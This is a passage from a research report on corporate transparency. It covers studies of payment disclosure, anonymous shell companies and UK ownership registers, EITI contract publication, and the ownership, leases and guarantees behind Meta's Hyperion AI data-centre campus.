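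Payment data for companies listed in the United States are now public, according to Oxfam America. Most of these companies were in Rauter's comparison group. Rauter expected displacement to weaken if disclosure rules covered more companies, because fewer competitors would remain outside them. Private and state-owned companies can still avoid disclosure if they are neither listed nor registered in a country that requires it.

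An exemption can also shift scrutiny. European banks are exempt from the new public tax rule because an older, less detailed one already covers them. Soffe and Incerti found that large banks' effective tax rates fell by more than seven percentage points after 2021, while campaigners turned their attention to other industries. Large banks' share prices rose around the announcement of the exemption. Rising interest rates may instead explain the fall in tax rates, since they increased bank profits in those years and tax payments often lag behind profits. If Soffe and Incerti are right, though, the exempt banks avoided more tax than before.

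### Why payment data do not reveal owners

None of these studies tested whether payment reports help anyone find out who owns a company. A report names the company that paid but not the people who own it, so the entry for a $30 million royalty would be the same whether the company belonged to a pension fund or to a relative of the oil minister. Rauter had to use a commercial database of licences to find out who held stakes in African oil blocks, and it identified only the companies that held the stakes, not the people who owned those companies.

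The confidential tax reports contain some information about corporate structure, because a group has to list its subsidiaries, but that list does not show who owns or controls the parent company.

Payment reports also don't show how much profit leaves the producing country or who receives it. In *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) found that oil, gas and mining multinationals book a third of their profits in countries with no extraction.

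Shaming requires a company that people have heard of. Campaigners can embarrass Total because it has customers, shareholders and a famous name. A company set up last year with a nominee director has little reputation to lose, and its real owner's reputation is safe while their name stays hidden. In Rauter's tests, companies with less press coverage changed their payments and investment less. Rauter did not examine who owned the companies that gained licences, so they could have been ordinary foreign competitors, state companies or fronts for local politicians.

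## Tests of whether ownership registers name the real owner

Ownership registers are meant to supply the names that payment reports leave out. Researchers have used two main methods to test whether those names are available and accurate. Some posed as customers and tried to buy companies without proving who they were. Others searched the registers for entries that name nobody or name someone unlikely to be the owner. Both groups found large gaps, many of which the law permits.

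### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no staff or business of its own, but it can hold a bank account or own a building. People usually buy one from a *corporate service provider*, a firm that files the paperwork and pays the fees. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering, requires governments to make sure the authorities can identify a company's beneficial owner. In practice, this depends heavily on whether providers ask their customers for identification.

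*Global Shell Games*, a 2012 report by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested this by sending 7,466 emails from 21 fictitious consultants to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and usually asked which identity documents the provider needed. In the ordinary version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In riskier versions, he worked in government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan, or for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. The researchers randomly assigned the emails to providers, so they could attribute differences in the replies to what the emails said.

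Of the providers that replied, including those that refused to sell a company, 22% asked for no identification and another 26% asked for something weaker than a certified copy of a photo identity document. The researchers took a certified copy to be the international standard. The 22% is more worrying, because even an uncertified passport scan gives the police something to follow. Among providers willing to sell a company, about 30% asked for no identification and only about a third met the standard.

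More than half of the emails got no answer. If providers ignored them out of suspicion, these figures would understate how well the rules work. The researchers therefore wrote again to the providers that hadn't replied, using another name and asking only whether they were still taking customers. More than 90% ignored that email too, so suspicion probably doesn't explain most of the missing replies.

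The results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms, show how little the customer's profile mattered:

| Email | No reply | No identification required | Certified identification required | Certified identification required, as a share of replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary customer | 45% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 9% | 15% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 5% | 15% | 37% |
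| Customer offers extra money for secrecy | 50% | 6% | 14% | 28% |

Fewer providers demanded certified documents from the customer who looked corrupt, which Findley and colleagues found especially worrying, but the last column shows that this was mostly because fewer providers answered him. Those that did answer treated him much like anyone else. The offer of extra money did not make providers more likely to sell an anonymous company, so the evidence is weak for Findley and colleagues' other conclusion, that many providers can be bribed to break the rules.

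### Tax havens did better than rich countries

The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 25 providers in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries before one offered a company without requiring identification. In a later paper, the team puts the number for rich countries at around 10, which is close to the figure for developing countries but still far below the figure for tax havens.

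The rankings of individual countries are less reliable. Providers in eight countries, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, never offered an anonymous company, but the ranking includes countries that received as few as 25 emails. If providers in such a country made the offer at the international average rate of 8.4%, there would still be an 11% chance of no offers in 25 attempts.

American providers were particularly lax about identification. About 77% of emails to them went unanswered, but of the providers that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 American providers asked for certified documents. The United States did not license these firms, while many havens had come under foreign pressure to regulate theirs.

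Official assessments poorly predicted how providers behaved. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed requests to 1,639 providers in 176 countries and compared the answers with the FATF's grades for each country. The grade for the rule on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in providers' compliance, and the grades for two related rules explained almost none. The FATF had graded countries largely on their laws, which a country can pass without checking whether anyone obeys them.

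### The same test ten years later

Governments tightened their rules on company ownership during the following decade, and several created public registers. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report a second round of the experiment from 2020–21, with about 5,400 new approaches:

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
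| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Among providers willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30% to about 40%. The researchers searched harder for providers the second time, some of the original firms had closed, and new ones had opened, so the rise may not mean that the industry got worse. They tentatively conclude only that there was no sign of improvement.

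Banks could act as a second check, because a shell company is of limited use without an account. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, formed high-risk and low-risk shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for accounts. A company's risk level made little difference to whether banks offered it an account or properly identified its owner.

The emails measured what providers offered to do, and some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The team stopped before that point because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. The experiment also did not test the new public registers, because an owner can be missing from a register even if the provider has a copy of their passport.

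### Companies that declare no owner

Since 2016, British companies have had to declare their "persons with significant control", who include anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes. Companies House, the government's company registry, publishes the declarations for free, and anyone can download the whole register and look for suspicious patterns.

A 2018 Global Witness audit of the register found that 87% of companies, almost 3.6 million, had named at least one beneficial owner. More than 335,000, or about 8%, declared that they had none, which is legal if nobody passes the threshold or controls the company in another way. The 8% measures how often the register names no owner, but the audit could not determine how many of those declarations were false.

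A year later, Global Witness' *Revealed UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* put the number at 336,224, almost unchanged. It also found 6,711 companies whose declared owner controlled more than 100 companies. Some of these people may really own large groups, but others are probably nominees. The pattern appears only in a search of the whole register, because the entry for any one of these companies shows an ordinary name.

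A flawed register can still provide useful leads. Global Witness (2018) compared one such register with other lists and found 345 companies with an owner who was disqualified from being a director, and 7,848 that shared an owner, officer or registered postcode with a company suspected of money laundering. A shared postcode is weak evidence, since one provider may register thousands of legitimate companies at its office, but it can help investigators decide where to look first.

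A company can also fail to make a declaration that the law requires. Tax Policy Associates' *50000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner* reports 50,000 such companies in the UK. It explains the rule with the example of an oligarch who controls a British company through a Panamanian one, whose shares are in the name of the oligarch's chef. The British company should declare the oligarch as its beneficial owner. Before 2016, a search of the public record would have gone no further than the Panamanian company.

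### Overseas owners of British property

In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain created a second register, for foreign companies that own property in the country. The government promised that the register would force anonymous owners to reveal their identities. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared it with land records for England and Wales as of 1 August 2023. Overseas entities, mostly companies, held 152,000 properties. For 109,000 of these properties (71%), essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public.

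The researchers found several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same property:

| Reason | Properties affected |
|---|---:|
| A trust is involved | At least 69,000 |
| The register names another company as an owner | 69,000 |
| The overseas entity appears not to have registered | 9,000–13,000 |
| The entity names no beneficial owner | About 11,000 |
| The entity names only people who control it, and nobody who benefits | 7,300 |
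| A partnership is involved | At least 2,400 |

Trusts are the largest problem because a trustee controls the asset on behalf of someone else, the beneficiary, who may receive the rent or the proceeds of a sale. If a foreign company owns a London office block and a professional trustee holds the company's shares for a minister's children, the public register shows the trustee. The company must also give Companies House the names of the children and of whoever set up the trust, but Companies House shares these only with the tax authority and law enforcement.

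The public entry was even less helpful if the foreign company was itself the trustee, because the company had to declare its own shareholders but did not have to mention the trust. Those shareholders might be the partners of a trust firm, with no personal interest in the property. Advani and colleagues identified about 700 such entities from words like "trustee" in their names, so they probably missed others. These entities held 18,000 properties, and for about 17,000 of those no part of the British government was collecting the details of the trust.

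An entity can often legitimately name another company as an owner, but the reader then has to continue the search in another register, which may be less reliable. In 17% of the cases where an entity named a company, the researchers found no valid legal basis for doing so. These entries covered about 8,000 properties.

The 71% figure reflects Advani and colleagues' view that the public should be able to see who benefits from each property. The government argued that the register's purpose was to identify the owners of the foreign company, and that details of trusts should stay confidential. Even by the government's definition, essential information was missing for 31% of the properties. That figure is more relevant to an agency with access to the confidential records, and the 71% figure is more relevant to a journalist or a tenant.

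César Poux, one of the researchers, told LSE that "most of the problems are because the legislation is flawed". Stricter enforcement would help with companies that failed to register, but would not reveal beneficiaries whose names the law keeps off the public record. The government has since consulted on widening access to trust data, according to the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data*.

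### Four relatives with 24% each

Suppose four relatives each own 24% of a company and an employee owns the other 4%. Together the relatives have 96% of the votes and can appoint the directors or sell the company's assets. But none of them owns more than 25%, so the company may declare that it has no beneficial owner. Four siblings with exactly 25% each would not meet the British threshold either, because it is set at more than 25%.

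Under British law, if the relatives have agreed, even informally, to use their votes together, each of them counts as holding the combined 96%. But an outsider can't see such an agreement, and the relatives may deny that it exists. They may be telling the truth, since members of a family don't always agree.

A lower threshold makes the scheme harder to organise. To divide 96% of the shares below a 10% threshold, the family would need at least ten holders with 9.6% each. Below a 5% threshold it would need twenty, with 4.8% each, and would have to trust all of them. Advani and colleagues recommend 5% for overseas entities. In their example, five sanctioned oligarchs each own a fifth of a company with a portfolio of expensive London property, and none of them would have to register.

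Nobody can measure this kind of avoidance from the ownership declarations alone, because people below the threshold don't appear in them. Among the overseas entities in the study, 2,300 reported no registrable owner, and only 31 were listed on a regulated stock market where large shareholders must declare themselves. The rest may have had many small investors, or a few who divided their shares to stay below the threshold. Overseas entities also did not have to report the size of each declared stake, so a reader could not tell whether the named owners held 30% of the company or all of it.

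British companies file lists of their shareholders, which could reveal four people with the same surname who each hold 24%. But Jofre and Knobel (2025) explain in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* that these lists are separate from the ownership register and not in a structured format. A researcher can therefore check one company by hand but would struggle to check millions.

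### Nominees with genuine passports

A nominee can hide the real owner from a register, whatever its ownership threshold. For *Signatures for Sale*, Nielson and Sharman (2022) searched the replies to more than 20,000 emails that the shell-company researchers had sent to providers and banks. None of the emails had asked for a nominee, but 473 replies mentioned a nominee or a local director or shareholder. The report gives this as 14% of the 3,373 replies from firms willing to do business. However, 75 of the 473 came from firms that refused the customer, and without them the share is about 12%.

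Some of these offers were innocent, since several countries require a local director. Others were explicit about secrecy. A provider in Vanuatu offered a "nominee beneficial owner" for about $2,800 plus 0.5% of the money passing through the company's bank account. A provider can also form the company in its own name and transfer it to the customer later. The register then becomes inaccurate after the transfer unless somebody updates it.

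Firms that asked for identification mentioned nominees in about 15% of their replies, compared with 8% for firms that didn't ask. A firm can therefore check a customer's passport and still help hide the customer from the public. The police may be able to get the customer's name from the firm if they know which firm to ask and it is in a country that will cooperate, but members of the public who consult the register will see only the nominee.

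Using a nominee is also risky for the owner, because a nominee director has the same legal powers as any other director and can refuse to give them up. Owners therefore ask nominees to sign undated resignation letters or to grant the owner a *power of attorney*, a document that lets one person act for another. These documents may be the best evidence of who really controls the company, but they are private and ownership registers would not normally contain them.

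### Registers for oil, gas and mining

Few countries fully meet the EITI's ownership requirement. In EITI's *Transparency trends*, a review from before January 2025, the organisation reports the results for the 25 countries that it had assessed against the full requirement in the 2019 Standard:

| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Exceeded the requirement | Armenia |
| Mostly met it | Ghana, Mongolia, Nigeria, Trinidad and Tobago |
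| Partly met it | 20 others |

Countries have made more progress on laws than on data. Of the 56 members at the time, 50 had set a reporting threshold and at least 33 had a legal framework for disclosure. At least 38 published some ownership information, up from 31 in 2019. More than half kept a register, but only a third of these registers, roughly ten, were open to the public.

Of the countries that had a threshold, half set it at 10% or lower, while 16 set it at 25% or more. The four relatives could therefore own mines in two countries and appear in only one country's register. At least 44 countries had defined which officials count as politically exposed, but only 32 included these people in their disclosure rules.

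An EITI assessment covers a country's laws, the completeness of its disclosures and its procedures for checking them. It does not test a sample of declarations to see whether they name the real owner. The EITI acknowledges that many countries lack comprehensive data or checks to verify it. A good EITI result is weak evidence that a register names the real owners, given how poorly the FATF's grades predicted the behaviour of providers.

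In *Final Independent Evaluation of the Opening Extractives Programme*, Iida, Kendall and Jahidi (2025) assessed a programme that helped 12 countries with their ownership registers. The EITI and Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership transparency, ran the programme. The programme commissioned the evaluation from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, which published it in September 2025. Nine of the countries proposed or passed supporting laws during the programme. More than 70% of survey respondents said that ownership data had become more available in their country or region, and more than 80% said that the programme had met its goals.

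Many of those consulted had taken part in the programme, and the evaluators caution that much of their evidence is self-reported. The survey may also have been very small. The 15.8% of respondents who saw little or no progress on data could be 3 people out of 19, and the 61.1% who saw stronger political commitment could be 11 out of 18. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but the decimals don't make the figures precise. Better access to data also doesn't mean that the data are correct.

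The evaluation also describes two licensing decisions, which may be better evidence because someone acted on the information. In the first, Armenia's Ministry of Territorial Administration compared an application for a geological exploration licence with the state ownership register. It found that some of the applicant's data came from a company that was not licensed with the government's subsoil department, and rejected the application because the data were unreliable. The register helped officials catch a problem, but they did not uncover a hidden owner. The account comes from an interview, and Armenian law did not yet require officials to make such checks.

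In the second case, from Ghana, the campaign group Northern Patriots in Research and Advocacy (NOPRA) investigated Cassius Mining and reported that several of its beneficial owners had criminal records in Australia. According to the evaluation, Ghana's mines minister responded in 2020 by telling the Minerals Commission not to renew the company's licence. NOPRA's director, Bismark Adongo, attended the programme's training, received a grant to investigate mining companies, and published the findings in December 2022.

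The dates make it hard to credit the programme with the minister's decision. The instruction came about two years before the article, and according to the evaluation, the programme's activities began in 2021. NOPRA may have given its findings to the minister before publishing them, so the investigation could still have led to the decision. In that case, the programme could claim credit for helping to publicise the case and put Adongo in touch with senior officials, but not for the loss of the licence.

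### What identity checks add

For its first nine years, the British register relied on companies to tell the truth. Findley, Gullo and colleagues mention entries for a "Mr XXXXXX" and for a Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven". On 18 November 2025, the government began requiring directors and persons with significant control to prove their identity, for example with a passport or driving licence. It applied the requirement to new appointees immediately and phased it in over 12 months for existing ones.

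Companies House says more than a million people verified their identities before the duty began. Compliance was patchy after that. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026, when the register contained about 5.5 million companies. Law Debenture's company blog post *Companies House and ECCTA* says Companies House had issued about 4.5 million verification codes, but only 47% of directors had included theirs in their companies' annual filings. *Companies House cracks down on ID non compliance*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says that on 26 August 2026 Companies House began contacting people who had not verified.

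These figures measure only paperwork. A late letter may mean only that someone forgot to file a code, and a director who has complied may still be a nominee. In the UK Government's *Third report on the implementation and operation of parts 1 to 3*, ministers credit the checks with deterring criminals, but counts of letters and codes cannot test that claim.

The identity checks should make it harder to register an invented person or use a stolen identity. They also let Companies House link all of a verified person's roles, so a nominee who fronts for hundreds of companies should be easier to spot. But Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) says verification is "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". The chef in the oligarch's scheme could pass with a genuine passport. The four relatives would not have to verify their identities as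 owners, because the company would not have to declare them.

According to the law firm CMS, the first phase also did not cover companies named as owners or companies that serve as directors. The overseas property register had a similar weakness from the start. The regulated professional who verified the information had to confirm the identity of each declared owner but did not have to check a statement that there was no owner to declare. To find a nominee or a false statement of this kind, somebody has to examine share transfers, voting agreements, powers of attorney and the source of the money.

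New Zealand tried to make nominee directors easier to hold responsible. After a scandal over shell companies, it changed the law in 2014 to require every company to have a director living in the country, with limited exceptions for Australian residents. It also set up a 17-person team to enforce the rules. When Nielson and Sharman tried to form a company there in 2018, they found that local providers would no longer act as nominee directors because they could be held liable. They believe that criminals' use of New Zealand companies fell significantly, but they give no measurement. Some of those criminals may have bought companies elsewhere instead.

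## What published contracts reveal about control

A register that named every owner correctly would still leave out what those owners had agreed to. The owner of a building may have leased all of it to someone else for 20 years, and a lender may have the right to take over the building. Only the agreements show this. One online collection holds nearly 3,000 oil, gas and mining documents from 99 countries, according to Publish What You Pay, but the leases behind AI data centres are mostly private.

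An oil or mining contract sets the royalty, the state's share of production and the company's duties to nearby communities. It may also contain a *stabilisation clause*, which limits the government's ability to change the rules for that project. Under such a clause, a government can have promised not to raise taxes on the project even if it owns the oil in the ground and most of the shares in the company pumping it.

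### How much of the text is public

The EITI has required its members to publish new and amended contracts since January 2021, but most of the growth in publication came earlier. Publish What You Pay compared three counts of the members that had deliberately published at least one contract:

| Year of count | Countries | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 29 of 51 | 57% |
| 2020 | 37 of 53 | 70% |
| 2023 | 40 of 57 | 70% |

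The EITI's *Unlocking progress* gives slightly better figures. It reports that the number of countries publishing contracts rose from 35 in 2021 to 41 of 55 in October 2024. Before publication became mandatory, NRGI's *Past the Tipping Point* found that nine more countries had released contracts since the EITI began encouraging them to in 2013, but cautioned that it was hard to attribute the increase to the policy.

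Publishing one contract is weak evidence that a country discloses its contracts fully. In the 2023 survey, only ten countries published all or nearly all of their contracts in every sector the researchers assessed, and 17 published none. Most of the others published only the main document. Only 11 countries reported publishing contracts amended after the start of 2021, and few published annexes beyond those attached to the contract. A reader who has a 2010 contract without its later amendments may be relying on an outdated royalty rate.

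Outsiders usually can't tell what is missing, either. Ten countries published a list of active contracts, and five of those lists fully met the EITI's requirements. Guyana's list contained only the public documents. Only Côte d'Ivoire, Mexico and the Republic of the Congo had lists good enough to confirm that they had published everything signed or amended since January 2021. For Côte d'Ivoire and Mexico, the lists could confirm this only for oil and gas.

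National disclosure laws have not always led governments to publish contracts. Nigeria's Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 is unusually thorough because it covers *side letters*, separate agreements that can change or clarify the main contract. It requires the regulator to publish contracts, amendments and side letters with the national oil company within a year. Yet in 2023 Nigeria was one of four countries that had a disclosure law but published no contracts. Another was the Central African Republic, whose constitution gives the government eight days to publish a signed contract.

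Senegal did much better by first listing every contract and marking the ones it had not published. By the time of its 2021 EITI report, it had published 250 of the 251 contracts.

### What publication changed

The strongest claim that disclosure had an effect comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to the EITI, disclosure let people scrutinise the Sicomines deal, an agreement with Chinese partners that links mining to infrastructure, and this contributed to its renegotiation in 2024. The Independent's *Can Africa harness open data for contract transparency?*, relaying the EITI secretariat's account, reports that an EITI review of a Congolese copper and cobalt contract, apparently the same one, helped the country secure another $4 billion. The EITI has an interest in the claim, and the government had its own reasons to want more money, but the review gave the government's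 negotiators specific terms to challenge.

Guyana had less success. After ExxonMobil's large oil discovery in the Stabroek block, public pressure led to the release of the production-sharing contract in 2017. Analysts examined the terms and critics called for a better deal, but the EITI's account records no change to the contract. Publishing a contract can show that its terms are poor without giving the government a right to renegotiate them.

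Some contract terms are hard to find in payment data. In Trinidad and Tobago's production-sharing contracts, taxes and royalties come out of the government's share of the oil and gas left after costs. EITI reports that its national office analysed six of these contracts and found that the government's share fully covered the taxes and royalties only when prices and production were high. A payment report could record the tax as received without showing that the state had funded it from its own share. The country's petroleum law keeps the contracts confidential, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

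### Did publication hurt the companies?

Companies have long objected that publishing contracts would help their competitors and scare off investors. By 2018, about 30 EITI countries had published more than 800 contracts, according to Kaieteur News (2018). It quoted Tom Butler, then head of the International Council on Mining and Metals, an association of large mining companies, as saying that publication had "not caused the sky to fall in". His remark is more persuasive than the same words from a campaigner because he represented the companies that stood to be harmed.

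The companies' later behaviour fits this view. Oxfam America reports that the association's members committed in September 2021 to publish their mineral development contracts with governments. In June 2023 it assessed 59 companies that support the EITI and found that 43 publicly backed contract disclosure. Companies that expected serious losses would probably not have supported disclosure, although those that join a transparency scheme are unlikely to be the most secretive.

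This is evidence against a disaster, but less serious harm could have gone unnoticed. Rauter found that companies invested less than their competitors after they had to report payments, and publishing a contract reveals more than reporting a payment. But those laws covered only some of the companies working in each country. A government that publishes all its contracts exposes every company's terms, so no competitor there gets an advantage from secrecy. Investors could still prefer another country, and nobody seems to have measured how many do.

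### The clauses that matter in a data-centre lease

A lease for a data centre can give a tenant more say over the site than its owner has. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond*, a briefing from Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that worked on the financing of Meta's Hyperion campus, explains which terms lenders want. The table combines its advice with the use and guarantee clauses in Meta's own deals:

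| Clause | What it settles | Typical or recommended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Whose machines can occupy the building | One tenant may take the whole campus |
| Length and renewal | How long the tenant's rights last | Often 15 years, with extensions at the tenant's choice |
| Minimum payments | Whether the tenant pays for capacity it doesn't need | Fixed rent, with the tenant also paying for taxes, insurance and maintenance |
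| Termination | Who can end the arrangement early | No right for the tenant to leave at will; a fee if it leaves for another reason |
| Residual value guarantee | Who loses if the building falls in value | The tenant covers some or all of the shortfall |
| Lender's step-in rights | Who takes over if the landlord defaults | The lender or an approved buyer, while the tenant stays if it keeps paying |
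| Assignment | Who may replace the tenant | The landlord must approve an outsider, using a test of credit rating or wealth |

These are the terms a developer would want in order to borrow cheaply. Actual leases may differ, since tenants with more bargaining power can get better terms.

The step-in clause shows the difference between ownership and use most clearly. If the landlord stops paying its debts, the lender can take the building and sell it. The tenant normally keeps its lease, so every registered owner could change while the same company continued training the same model there.

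The assignment clause limits who may take over the lease, but Clifford Chance recommends a financial test, which could exclude a well-known university and admit a wealthy company with a hidden owner. Lenders care whether the rent will be paid, but a regulator worried about export controls would need a different test. Limits on who may use the chips are more likely to appear in the cloud contract than in the building lease.

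Minimum payments show who has taken on the cost of computing, though not always who will use it. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta disclosed that it might have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sold to other customers. Meta therefore bears the risk of unsold capacity before anyone knows who will use it.

### Hyperion's majority owner and its tenant

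Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is the best-documented case of a cluster whose majority owner will not direct it. Meta (2025) announced in October 2025 that funds managed by Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of a joint venture to develop and own the campus, and Meta would keep 20%. The partners committed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes.

Meta will rent all the facilities once they are complete. It also manages construction and will manage the property. The main parties have very different powers:

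| Party | Stake or role | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Funds managed by Blue Owl | 80% of the venture | Mainly matters of ownership, such as finding a new tenant or selling the campus if Meta leaves |
| Meta | 20% of the venture, sole tenant and property manager | What runs there, and whether to stay when each lease term ends |
| Bondholders, including PIMCO and BlackRock | $27.3 billion of debt | Little while payments arrive, more after a default |

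The first row is partly inferred from Meta's accounts, because the joint-venture agreement is not public. If Blue Owl's investors wanted to train a model at Hyperion, they would have to wait for Meta to leave or persuade it to give up space.

An ownership register would mislead readers about Meta's role. It would omit Meta's stake if the reporting threshold were 25%, and list Meta as a minority investor if it were 10%. Even then, a reader would need the lease to learn that Meta was the only tenant.

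The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but apparently not the chips. The planned campus has a capacity of 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utilities cost $12 billion per gigawatt, which would come to about $25 billion for this campus, close to the venture's budget. Servers and networks would add roughly $54 billion, and Meta will presumably buy or rent those separately.

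Epoch AI expects outside investors to own part of Hyperion's computing, as they do at Colossus 2. But as Meta describes the venture, those investors would own most of the building and might not own any of the chips inside it.

Published accounts use the name "Beignet" for what seem to be two different companies. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025) uses it for the joint venture. S&P describes Beignet Investor LLC as the company that issued the debt to finance its partnership with Meta, which suggests that Beignet is Blue Owl's vehicle for holding its 80% stake, not the venture itself. S&P is probably right, since it rated the debt. A journalist using a register would need to know which company to look up.

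The figures may also cover only part of the final site. In July 2026, Meta raised its infrastructure budget for the campus to $50 billion and its planned size to 5 gigawatts (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). Ownership of the expansion could differ.

### Two meanings of control

According to Meta's accounts, Meta does not control the venture. Under American accounting rules, a company may have to include a venture's assets and debts in its own accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta decided that those activities were decisions about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants or selling properties. Since it can't make those decisions alone, it leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet.

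This test may be a reasonable way to judge a property investment, because the value of the campus after Meta leaves will depend heavily on who rents it next. But it has little to do with who decides which model the cluster trains, and a regulator who relied on it would contact Blue Owl rather than Meta.

Meta's decision to keep the venture off its books was a close call. Its auditor, EY, accepted the decision but listed it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion article in a financial trade magazine. Auditors use that label for questions that required especially difficult judgement. Credit analysts disagree. S&P thought the accounting was justified because Meta had enough freedom to leave, IFR reports. Moody's has warned that short leases and guarantees can make technology companies' obligations look smaller than they are, according to Capacity's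 *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing*.

### Who pays if Meta leaves

Meta's leases start in 2029 and last four years, with options to extend them to 20. The property news site Bisnow notes that leases for large data centres usually run for at least ten years. Meta puts its initial lease commitment at $12.31 billion, less than half the cost of developing the campus. Few investors would lend $27 billion based on that commitment alone.

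The guarantee fills most of the gap. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it during the first 16 years, and certain other conditions hold, it must pay the difference between the property's value at that time and a set threshold. The thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. Suppose that Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to $25 billion (an invented figure):

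| Value of the campus | Meta pays | Total available to the venture |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $30 billion | Nothing | $30 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Meta would therefore bear most of the loss if demand for AI collapsed, even though it owns only a fifth of the venture. Blue Owl and the bondholders would lose money if they were owed more than the threshold, if the campus sold for less than its estimated value, or if Meta left after the guarantee expired.

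Meta reports a maximum exposure of $45.99 billion. The guarantee, the initial rent and the $2.37 billion book value of its stake account for about $42.7 billion of this. Most of the remaining $3.3 billion is presumably money Meta has yet to invest. Meta considers a payment under the guarantee unlikely and has recorded no liability for it.

Lenders treated the guarantee as essential. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war for the debt. The technology news site The Information reports that S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. Yet S&P counts the guarantee as zero when it calculates Meta's own debts. Both treatments make sense only if Meta is very unlikely to leave.

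Meta has since repeated the structure in El Paso, Texas. Meta (2026) announced that BlackRock's funds would own 80% of a $14 billion campus, with the same four-year leases and a guarantee of about $13 billion. Meta will be the "initial sole occupant".

### The electricity customers

The guarantee protects investors, but other people could also lose money if Meta left. On 20 August 2025, Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved the utility Entergy Louisiana's plan to build three gas plants to supply Hyperion, originally estimated to cost $3.2 billion. The customer on the electricity contract was Laidley LLC, then a Meta subsidiary. Beignet Investor LLC registered in Delaware on the day of the approval.

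In *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, Miller (2026) represented two groups that had opposed the approval and asked the commission to reopen the matter. Miller argues that Beignet had become Laidley's parent and that regulators had probably approved the plants without knowing about the change. Entergy had assured regulators that termination payments, credit insurance and a guarantee from Laidley's parent company would protect other customers. According to the motion, Meta had signed the only guarantee but was no longer the parent, and Beignet owned nothing apart from the data centre.

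The registration date suggests that Meta and Blue Owl were preparing the deal before the vote, but it doesn't prove that Entergy knew about it. The motion also tends to treat two contracts as one. Meta can leave its lease after four years, while Laidley's electricity contract runs for 15. If Meta left, Laidley would still owe the money but might be unable to pay without a tenant.

Whether Meta would then have to pay depends on the wording of its guarantee. Selling a subsidiary does not normally cancel a guarantee given on its behalf, but the terms may allow it. Miller asked the commission to make Entergy file a guarantee signed by the current parent and a legal opinion that the guarantee was binding. If the full set of agreements had been public in August 2025, regulators could have checked the guarantee's terms before they voted.

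### Secrecy agreements with local officials

Residents often learn the name of a data centre's user late because their own officials have promised not to reveal it. *Transparency*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter rules for the industry, cites a count showing that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed non-disclosure agreements. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that several state and local officials in Louisiana signed such agreements with a technology company over a project in Boyce, where residents were surprised to learn of the negotiations.

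A company with an unrevealing name can keep the user hidden even in public documents. The title of Entergy's application for the Hyperion plants mentioned only a "single customer" in north Louisiana, and most readers would not have recognized Laidley's name. Officials can refuse to accept this secrecy. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

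Developers justify confidentiality by saying that publicity would tip off competitors and affect negotiations over tax incentives. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy* reports another argument, that secrecy helps them avoid breaking insider-trading rules. An official who knew that a listed company was about to announce a huge investment could profit by buying its shares.

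These concerns are real, but most are temporary. A competitor can't take the site once the developer has bought it, and there is no inside information to trade on after the announcement. The tax negotiation is different, because secrecy there also benefits the company at the town's expense. If residents don't know that the applicant is one of the richest companies in the world, they can't judge whether it needs a tax break, and they can't easily compare the offer with what the same company accepted elsewhere.

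Some local governments limit how long project details can stay secret. Pima County, Arizona, ends its non-disclosure agreements 90 days before a public body votes and requires full disclosure during that period. Tucson requires project documents to be public 90 days before any public meeting. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, went further and barred its officials and employees from signing such agreements on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

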